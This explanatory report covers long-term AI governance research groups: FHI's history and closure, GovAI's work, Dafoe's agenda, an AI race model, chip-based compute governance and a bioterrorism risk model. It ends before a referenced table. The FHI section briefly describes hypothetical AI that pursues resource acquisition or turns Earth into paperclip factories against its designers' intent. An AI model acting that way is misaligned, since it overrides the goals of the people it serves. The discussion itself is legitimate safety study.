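# Research organisations working on long-term AI strategy: what each does, who funds them and how they relate to AI companies

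## What AI strategy research is, and the groups that do it

AI strategy research studies which outcomes and intermediate goals people should aim for as artificial intelligence advances. It comes before the drafting of particular policies. It is part of the wider field of AI governance, a term that covers both the laws, institutions, company rules and norms that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who set up a research programme on the subject at Oxford University in 2017. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019) defines governance both descriptively, as the processes by which societies make and carry out decisions, and normatively, as a good set of such processes, one that is effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive.

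Most of the founders and funders came to the subject through longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists reason that most people who will ever live may live in the future. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, derives the view from neutrality about time: if the date of a person's life makes no moral difference, safeguarding future people matters as much as safeguarding present ones. Longtermists pay special attention to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, because they consider such a catastrophe the worst event. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term for the risk of severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity recovers.

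Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, used the term this way in its winter 2020–21 statement of priorities, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, and added that such AI need not be generally intelligent. A few narrow systems could qualify if the United States and Russia used them to automate parts of nuclear command and this caused an unintended war. Dafoe used a broader definition in his own work, "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power", so that the field could learn from people who study smaller effects. He conceded that this might draw attention away from the largest effects.

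### Why technical safety is not enough

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research group that housed Dafoe's programme, worked on methods for building AI that reliably does what its developers want. This is an obvious thing to work on if the long-term future matters a great deal and advanced AI could decide how it goes. According to Sandberg, FHI's members came to think that a technical solution might not be enough, because getting people to develop and deploy safe AI was a separate set of problems. Someone would still have to decide who builds the systems, how fast and under what rules.

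Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, drew the boundary this way: AI safety concerns how AI is built, AI governance the institutions and settings in which people build and use it. He named four sources of catastrophe:

- Lie detection, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could make a totalitarian state very hard to remove.
- AI could tempt a great power into a preventive war, or speed up a crisis beyond what people can manage.
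- Developers could build superhuman systems whose aims do not match human values.
- Competition could force every actor, again and again, to trade away what it values for the power to keep competing.

Only the mismatch of aims is an engineering failure. The other three could happen even if machines do exactly what their owners ask. According to Dafoe, even the engineering failure has a political cause, because safety work takes time and money, and companies or countries in a race have a reason to skimp on both.

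Dafoe illustrated the problem by imagining a leading AI company that concludes, a year from the time of writing, that a big push would give it superhuman abilities in strategic fields within 6 to 24 months. Nobody knows which abilities will come first or how hard it will be to make them safe. The company must decide what to do, whom to tell, and what it could offer its rivals so that they do not act out of fear. Dafoe sees governance research as preparation for this and similar situations.

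The argument has weaknesses. Its urgency in 2018 rested partly on a survey in which the median AI expert gave about a 10% chance that AI would outdo all humans at all tasks within a decade, and about 25% within two decades. Dafoe himself warned that nobody had shown these experts to be good at assigning probabilities. He also wrote that the right institutions could radically reduce the risks and plausibly eliminate them, a strong claim given that the field had not yet worked out what those institutions were. But the argument depends less on longtermism than its history suggests. An essay on the Future of Humanity Institute's website argued that people concerned only with present-day policy also have reason to invest in AI governance.

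### Dafoe's 2018 research agenda

Dafoe sorted the open questions into three clusters and compared them to aspects of building a new city. The technical landscape is like the price and strength of steel, which determine what is possible and at what cost. AI politics is like the quarrels between developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance is like the master plan that all of them might accept.

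Work on the technical landscape tries to establish what advanced systems will be able to do, in what order the abilities will arrive, and how progress depends on computing power, talent, data and time. It also covers the cost of safety, and whether outsiders could tell a safe system from an unsafe one, without which no treaty inspector could do the job. Dafoe put the question of sudden, broad progress first, because if most abilities arrive together, research on their likely order is wasted. One mechanism he described is easy to put in symbols. Let progress be

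f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z),

where the three letters stand for inputs that are all necessary, say computing power, data and algorithms. If Y and Z are already at 1 and X is at 0, progress is 0, however plentiful the other two. Raise X to 1 and progress jumps to 1 at once. A stock of idle computers could wait in this way for one good algorithm.

AI politics covers surveillance, unemployment and inequality within countries, the support governments may give their own AI industries, and war and peace. Dafoe thought international security might be the most important part. It includes what would start a race between states, how dangerous the race would be, and which agreements could prevent or end it. Research on ideal governance studies what people would build together if they could cooperate. Dafoe argued for starting this work early because principles are easier to write into institutions while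 the stakes are relatively low, and because powerful actors will cooperate more readily today if they can see a long-term plan that respects their interests.

Dafoe did not rank the questions in the agenda. He left researchers to choose among them by weighing how important, tractable and neglected each one was against their own skills and interests. He said he had concentrated on extreme risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritised extreme stakes. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good for a given amount of money or time.

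### From a goal to a rule in force

*The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022) describes the route from research to action as a spectrum. Strategy research picks high-level goals, and tactics research looks for plans to achieve them. Policy development turns a plan into a precise proposal, advocacy brings the proposal to people with authority, and in implementation, civil servants or company staff put it into practice. Clarke calls the aim of strategy research "strategic clarity", a phrase taken from Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy.

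At the strategy stage, researchers ask, for example, whether limits on very large training runs, the computations in which AI models learn from data, would make the world safer at all. Open Philanthropy said it was unsure about regulation in general. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, but they might also increase it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. The foundation uses the term "sign uncertainty" for doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, which comes on top of the usual doubt about whether anyone can reach it.

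Its worked example shows why the risk of harm matters to a funder. A $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If 20 percentage points of that 60% become a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units. The cost per unit doubles to $50,000, although the grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm. *A summary of current work in AI governance*, a later overview on the forum LessWrong, reports more agreement on intermediate goals than before, but significant questions remain open. It also says that much strategy work is never published, so outsiders cannot easily check how well founded the agreement is.

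If strategists decide that somebody should supervise the largest training runs, tactics researchers need a tool for doing so. The usual candidate is a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a model falls under a rule. A developer can estimate computation before training starts, but not what the finished model will be able to do. However, as the formula above shows, a better algorithm can raise ability with no extra computation, so a dangerous model may fall below a fixed threshold. Rising budgets also push more and more models above it. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the successor to Dafoe's Oxford programme, have forecast how many models will exceed various thresholds through 2028, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A regulator needs such forecasts to know how many developers it will have to watch.

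Policy development involves settling the exact wording of a rule, such as whether later training of a finished model counts towards the total, and who carries the duty when one firm modifies a model that another firm trained. Clarke warns that a subtle loophole can make a regulation useless. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the elementary steps of computer arithmetic) poses systemic risk, and it gives the developer extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. This is much milder than a literal limit, since a developer that meets the duties may train a model of any size.

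Advocacy means deciding who should make a request, to whom and when. Clarke describes policy work as involving relatively little solitary thinking and many meetings, in which people learn which officials have authority, what those officials care about and which other groups might support the request. Implementation follows once a rule exists. In the European case, Markus Anderljung of GovAI served as a vice-chair in drafting a Code of Practice, which explains how companies could meet their obligations under the Act. People doing this work often pass what they learn back to the researchers, so the five stages rarely happen in order.

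Open Philanthropy's favourite precedent comes from nuclear weapons. In 1991 two foundations paid for a task force on the arsenal of the collapsing Soviet Union. The president of one of them, Carnegie, arranged for the people who wrote its report to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. That year the senators introduced a bill that one of the report's writers had helped to draft, and by 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Open Philanthropy offers the story only as evidence that governing a technology can have very large effects, and says it does not mean to liken AI to loose warheads. The comparison also makes AI strategy work look easier than it is, because persuading people of a danger is a hard first stage, and nobody in 1991 needed persuading that a stolen warhead would be bad.

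### The seven groups

Clarke guessed in January 2022 that around 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for the very long-term effects of AI. He named ten organisations where some people did strategy research, including one funder, Open Philanthropy, and two AI companies, OpenAI and DeepMind. The other seven are research groups. Their legal forms differ a good deal, which affects how quickly they can hire and whom they can hope to influence.

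A university institute gains academic standing, doctoral students and colleagues in other departments, but it needs its faculty's consent to hire or raise money. Sandberg says GovAI left Oxford in 2021 because of restrictions like these.

An independent nonprofit chooses its own staff, pay and research plan. But it has to manage its own accounts, contracts and offices, and it has no parent body to support it when donors leave.

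A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that holds money and employs staff for a project that isn't a legal entity. This lets a new group start work before it has set up its own organisation. The sponsor cannot hand over full control because it is legally responsible for the spending, and a crisis at the sponsor also affects the project.

A think tank writes for officials, in their terms and when they face a decision. It cannot make them listen, and one with US charitable status may do only limited lobbying.

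These forms overlap. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank inside a university. GovAI left its university in 2021 but counts 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation. Its starting date also varies by source. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* traces its work to 2016, while Sandberg dates the start of the Oxford programme to 2017. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is still part of Cambridge University, where the Institute for Technology and Humanity now lists it as one of its three centres.

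| Group | Founded | Place | Main question | Main audience | Latest dated status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | Oxford | What could end or transform humanity's future? | Academics, later also policymakers | Closed on 16 April 2024 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 2016 or 2017 | London; Oxford until April 2025 | How can decision-makers manage the transition to advanced AI? | Governments and AI companies | Independent, with 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025 |
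| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | Cambridge | What could cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and what would reduce the risk? | Academics and policymakers | Active university centre in 2026 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | 2011 | United States, no central office | Which catastrophic risks most need attention, and what would reduce them? | Risk researchers and policymakers | Active in 2024 |
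| Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) | 2013, under another name | London | How can people prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, and the suffering it could cause? | Researchers and AI developers | Active in 2025; raising money for 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities | 2018 | United States, mostly remote | Which problems and projects deserve money and effort? | Funders and nonprofits | Active in 2025; its AI policy team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) |
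| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 2019 | Washington, DC | What do new technologies mean for national and international security? | US government | Active in 2025 as a centre of Georgetown University |

The label "longtermist" fits some of these groups better than others. CLR accepts it. Its name refers to the long term, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) gives its purpose as reducing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. FHI helped to develop longtermism. CSER's stated concern with extinction and collapse does not depend on a special view about distant generations, since either event would also kill people alive today.

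GovAI's focus has shifted since 2018, when Dafoe wrote his agenda for readers who put extreme stakes first. GovAI now states its mission as helping decision-makers navigate the transition to advanced AI, and its researchers spent part of 2025 comparing the cost of data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. CSET presents itself as a security policy centre, and a reader of its work could easily miss its link with longtermism, which is through its funding. Open Philanthropy supported CSET from a portfolio with longtermist aims, to advise governments on matters such as great-power competition over technology. Open Philanthropy's policy was to fund useful work whether or not the recipient was interested in transformative AI.

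## The Future of Humanity Institute: how the field began and why its first home closed

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had also studied physics and computational neuroscience, founded FHI in 2005. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, had just given Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in its history. A small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough (2024), describes how Bostrom shielded them from ordinary academic life. They did not have to teach, and over time felt less pressure to publish in the usual journals.

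Sandberg, who joined FHI in January 2006 and stayed until it closed, says it treated most topics the same way. Its members looked for an important question that other academics were neglecting and tried to get some first results, to show that it could be studied. If the question still seemed important, they held workshops, proposed research directions and drew other people in. Once a field existed, they left it to others.

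Whole brain emulation, the idea of copying the structure of a brain into software, went through most of these steps. FHI held a workshop on it in 2007 and in 2008 published a roadmap of the technology required. A small research community grew up around the roadmap. By contrast, the academic debate on the ethics of human enhancement, FHI's main subject in its first years, had settled into fixed positions by about 2010, and most of the staff turned to catastrophic risks and AI because they thought these mattered more.

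In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and Sandberg says they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. He also says that for many topics, people outside FHI did most of the work of building the field.

### The turn to AI

In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a book of its own. FHI circulated an early manuscript in January 2011 at its first conference explicitly about AI, where Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the new company DeepMind, spoke. FHI then hired two technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Bostrom published the book as *Superintelligence* in 2014.

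Two ideas from earlier papers by FHI members support the book's warning. The orthogonality thesis is that a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals give a system reasons to do some of the same dangerous things, such as acquiring resources. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, somebody tells a system to increase a factory's output of paperclips. If the system can improve itself, it may end up turning the Earth into paperclip factories without any malice.

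Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI, disagreed with part of this picture. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people could get most of the benefits from many separate AI services, few of which would need to act as agents with their own goals. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute made a related criticism in Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), saying that AI seemed to be heading towards many systems rather than a single one that takes over the world. But he thought it harsh to call the older forecast a mistake, since hardly any meaningful AI existed when Bostrom made it, and he said the technology might still turn back towards a single system.

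The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Ough suggests this attention may have had a downside, because people like Altman might have been slower to see how powerful advanced AI could be if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Bostrom says it is too early to tell whether FHI did good overall.

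FHI's funding also changed after the book. Sandberg's breakdown for 2005–2016 gives 60% to the Oxford Martin School, the research school that Martin's donation created, 20% to the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% to private donors. These figures must be approximate, because they total 100% without the European Union money that funded FHI's early project on enhancement. The amounts he lists for the three sources total a little over £4 million. Amlin's share paid for research on whether insurers were creating a shared danger by relying on the same few catastrophe models. Sandberg considered the work useful but not a natural fit.

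Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times the first-decade amounts combined and came from the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. FHI could now choose its own topics. It started a two-year programme for young researchers and scholarships for doctoral students, and grew to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. But it never spent a large part of the £13.3 million, because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped FHI's hiring altogether. Looking back, Sandberg values long-term funding with few restrictions more than large sums.

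### "Racing to the Precipice"

FHI's researchers also asked what would happen if several groups tried to build a very powerful AI at the same time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of such a race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

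A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ determines how much skill matters compared with haste. Dropping all precautions gains a team at most one point, which is a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but little if they range from 0 to 10.

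Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

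s = μ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses s = 1/5 and the risk rises to 80%. A team in a crowded race rarely wins, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness, but a little extra haste improves its chances as much as it would in a two-team race.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability x but not the others'. In equilibrium it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is of the second team. With a lead of Δ it chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. The formulas give these risks of disaster for μ = 2 and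 e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Its own capability only | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Every team's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Knowledge of the teams' relative strength raises the danger here because teams can use it to decide when to take risks. A team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to cut corners. A strong leader that knows a rival is close behind risks losing its lead by being careful.

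Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They summarise this as more information leading to more danger, but it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 67% when each team knows all capabilities and 78% when each knows only its own. More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams.

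To reduce the risk from such a race, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and favouring research approaches in which haste gains little. In the table's two-team race, with all capabilities known, halving e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 41.7% to 22.9%. They are less sure about secrecy, which would keep teams ignorant of one another but could also prevent the trust that an agreement needs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists secrecy among the harms of racing because it makes public debate about the risks harder.

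The model assumes that less caution means more disasters, so it can't show how dangerous AI is. It also assumes that only one team wins and that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. Later researchers have changed some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), development takes many rounds, and careful developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly. The risk of disaster falls only on developers who ignore safety, whereas in the FHI model a disaster harms everyone.

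A more basic objection is that racing may not be in a competitor's interest at all. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race, though it accepts that haste reduces safety. The FHI model is still often cited, including in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

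Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas described a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", which can arise even among people who mean well. Suppose five laboratories must each decide whether to publish a discovery that would do harm, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Sandberg says people in this position should follow a shared rule or, better, set up institutions that coordinate their decisions.

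### The closure

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. Ough reports that the faculty sometimes relaxed the hiring freeze after negotiation, but by June 2022 staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who needed his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April.

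The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" in its closing statement, and Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One of FHI's administrators counted 308 emails between the approval of a small grant and the day it could be spent. Administrative obstacles also stopped FHI from expanding a COVID-19 forecasting project that Jan Kulveit had led during the first wave. Kulveit wanted to extend it to the whole world, and a philanthropic funder offered the money, but accepting it through the university proved too difficult, partly because he wanted to hire outside software engineers.

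This is mostly the view of people who worked at FHI, and Sandberg warns that his history is not unbiased. Oxford has said very little. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly reviews how it organises research and that "the decision was made to close the Future of Humanity Institute". The spokesperson also recognised FHI's "important contribution" to its field and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Ough sent detailed questions and received the same statement. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

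Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of FHI's staff, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The faculty complained about FHI staff who used Gmail instead of the university's email or travelled without risk assessments, and it once had to pay the monthly charges for a visitor's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel. These were minor problems, but FHI had few friends in the faculty to overlook them. It had grown larger than the faculty and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

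Sandberg's list of failures supports much of this. He writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages. He also thinks it kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as it grew. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, made a similar criticism in his August 2021 resignation letter to Bostrom. He praised Bostrom as a thinker but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom says it set FHI back by about a year. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more independence. FHI staff say the university reacted badly to this.

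In January 2023 a scandal arose over an email that Bostrom had written in 1996, aged 23. He released it himself on 9 January because he had learned that a critic was about to publish it. He had sent it to a mailing list of transhumanists, who want to radically improve human biology and lifespans. He wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, said he thought this was true, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the claim. He says he apologised within 24 hours of sending it.

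In his 2023 apology, Bostrom repudiated the email as "disgusting" and called unequal access to education, nutrition and health care deeply unfair. But he left open whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, saying it was outside his expertise. One former member of FHI told Ough that the apology was insensitive. Émile P. Torres, the critic who had found the email, took both texts as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated. That August, it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

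The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before Bostrom published it. Most of the decline in staff had also happened by then. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had contributed to the closure and was told it had not. Oxford has not contradicted him. But the affair may have ended FHI's last chance of being rescued. During the suspension Bostrom could not contact his colleagues, and Ough reports that the university would not discuss FHI's future with anyone else.

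Some press coverage emphasised Musk's support for FHI. Ough quotes a Guardian headline that called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher". 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* listed Musk first among FHI's funders and did not mention Open Philanthropy. Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell puts Musk's 2015 donation at £1 million, against almost £15 million from Open Philanthropy. FHI's links with effective altruism had also hurt its reputation after the cryptocurrency business of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to the movement, collapsed in fraud in 2022. There is no direct evidence that any of this influenced Oxford's decision.

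The most convincing explanation for FHI's closure is a long administrative quarrel that both sides handled badly. The Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on longtermist questions in the Faculty of Philosophy, was still open in November 2024, so the faculty's rules did not make such research impossible. Ough describes that institute as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. FHI also hired people on two- or three-year contracts and extended only about 30% of them, so that it could take chances on unusual candidates. This made FHI easier to close, because the faculty could let the contracts run out.

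FHI's leaders considered appointing a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or moving to the Faculty of Physics. They also considered leaving the university, but many staff valued the Oxford name. GovAI did leave Oxford and survived. Bostrom now wishes he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

### Where the people and topics went

In 2024, Bostrom published *Deep Utopia*, a book about life after AI has gone well. He told Ough that he was "a free man" and had had enough of academia. He planned to stay in his field but preferred shorter projects to another book, because he expected human-level AI soon. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, a new institute in Stockholm. As of 2025, he was finishing *Grand Futures*, a book on the physical limits of what civilisations can achieve.

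Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI, and Drexler continues to work on AI governance and strategy. By 2025 Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a widely read book on existential risk, had joined Forethought. This Oxford nonprofit studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Other former staff work in government agencies, think tanks and AI companies. Jan Leike, for example, led alignment work at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. He had earlier helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models on people's judgements of their answers.

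FHI's topics have spread as well. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge while he was still FHI's administrator. In its last years FHI began to study whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration, and Ough finds that people now take this question more seriously. But Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that much of the institute's work was low quality and perhaps even harmful. She thinks FHI was wrong to treat AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers, because the same institutions and incentives can produce all of them. FHI's defenders reply that studying those deeper causes is worthwhile but unlikely to bring quick results, especially for a small institute.

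Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty of Philosophy. The lab had entirely new staff and promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing.

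## GovAI: research, training and advice on governing advanced AI

GovAI left Oxford in 2021 but had no legal entity of its own until 2024. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, was its fiscal sponsor in the meantime. In 2024 GovAI set up an American charity and a British company controlled by that charity. It also turned its advisory board into a formal board of directors, and Dafoe left the board. GovAI therefore counts 2025 as its first full year of independence.

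GovAI more than doubled its operations team in 2024 because independence meant taking over the work its sponsor had done. In 2025, it spent $11.9 million, almost twice the $6.07 million it spent in 2024. Staff accounted for about 60% of spending in both years. Spending on facilities grew fastest, from about $0.6 million to about $2.4 million, partly because GovAI moved its British office to central London and had to fit it out. Full-time staff rose from about 30 to 40 over the year, and the research team grew from 11 to 17.

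### Fellowships

Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, thinks governments and other institutions lack both research on AI and people who understand it. GovAI therefore runs a three-month fellowship in which newcomers carry out a supervised project, attend seminars and meet people in the field. Applications rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025.

Garfinkel's introduction to GovAI's annual report puts the number of fellows in 2025 at 74, while the chapter on training puts it at 81. The higher number fits the 125% growth GovAI reports, since it had 36 fellows in 2024. If 81 is right, about one applicant in 220 got a place, compared with about one in 28 in 2023.

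According to GovAI, about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary posts or other fields, including AI safety. It is hard to tell how much the fellowship contributed, because people who can win such a competitive place might have found similar jobs anyway. Comparing them with the many applicants who narrowly missed a place would help. In a 2024 survey, former fellows estimated on average that the programme had advanced their careers by a year and would increase their impact by 50%, but they had to guess what they would have done without it.

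GovAI also offers one-year visiting posts, which 15 researchers held in 2025. Some of its staff spend part of their time working in the UK's technology department or the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

### Governing AI through its chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control AI more easily through its hardware than through its other inputs. Four of the paper's 19 authors were at GovAI, and five, including the lead author, Girish Sastry, were at OpenAI. OpenAI would have to obey many of the rules that the paper discusses.

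Developers need data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people. Anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost, and laws against copying work badly across borders. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Skilled people have rights to privacy and free association, and nobody has a good way to measure talent. Computer chips are easier to control for four reasons:

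- Large AI projects are hard to hide. They often need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.
- Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it.
- Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- Few firms make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

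Governments could use these properties to see who is building powerful AI, for example by keeping an international register of chips or requiring cloud companies to report large training runs. They could also direct computing power towards defensive projects or ones that benefit the public. To enforce rules, they could require several parties to approve a risky training run before the hardware will carry it out. The authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable, and present them as sketches.

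Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating AI before anyone uses it, although most industries face rules on how people sell and use a product. They point out that a finished model needs far less hardware to run than to train, so a thief could run a copy almost anywhere. A single user could also spread a dangerous design around the world, and a model could do harm inside the company that built it before any release.

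They want controls to apply only to very large amounts of computing. Specialised AI chips for data centres were less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so most computer users would not notice the controls. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers who bought enough computing power for a training run of 10^26 operations. The paper estimates that such a run would cost at least $100 million, but its own assumptions imply about $520 million. A chip that performs 990 trillion operations a second, at 30% of capacity, would need about 94 million hours, at $5.60 an hour. The $100 million matches the paper's estimate for GPT-4, which took a fifth as many operations. Correcting the mistake strengthens their case, since even fewer organisations could afford such a run.

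Sastry and colleagues concede that hardware controls will get weaker as chips and algorithms improve. If progress halved the cost of a given ability every year, a model that costs $500 million to train today would cost about $500,000 in ten years, and no regulator could watch everyone with that much money. Some specialised models, including military ones, may be dangerous even though they need little computing power. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the most powerful, governable systems early to develop defences against what others will later be able to build cheaply. On this view, chip controls give people time to prepare, and their value depends on how well people use that time.

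Controls also give people reasons to evade them. Chinese buyers have responded to US export restrictions by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and using chips that the rules don't cover. In the long run, the restrictions give China a stronger incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. If it succeeds, chip production will no longer have the concentration that made the controls possible. This is a serious problem for any plan to deny chips to a rival, but less so for a register that leaves owners free to use their chips.

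The paper compares chips to enriched uranium, which inspectors have tracked for decades, but notes where the comparison fails. Chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them the same way. Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon is of little use without the material, but someone who obtains a trained model can skip the expensive training. Even perfect control of chips would therefore do little about a model that its developer had published or failed to protect.

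A government could also abuse the power these controls give it to monitor and cut off large-scale computing. Sastry and colleagues propose legal limits on what regulators may demand, court review, and technology that would show whether a computation followed the rules without revealing anything else about it. Some of this technology still needs basic research. They also want regulators to reassess their thresholds at least once a year.

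### Righetti's model of bioterrorism risk

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a test score is not an estimate of how many people might die. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, who started GovAI's threat modelling team, tries to use such scores to estimate that number. He considers only individuals or very small groups who make a virus and cause an epidemic, not states, larger terrorist groups or weapons such as anthrax.

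Righetti imagines an AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates satisfactory. He then estimates how many people have the money and education to try, how many could succeed, and how many would want to. The arrows in the table show what changes when the AI becomes available without safeguards.

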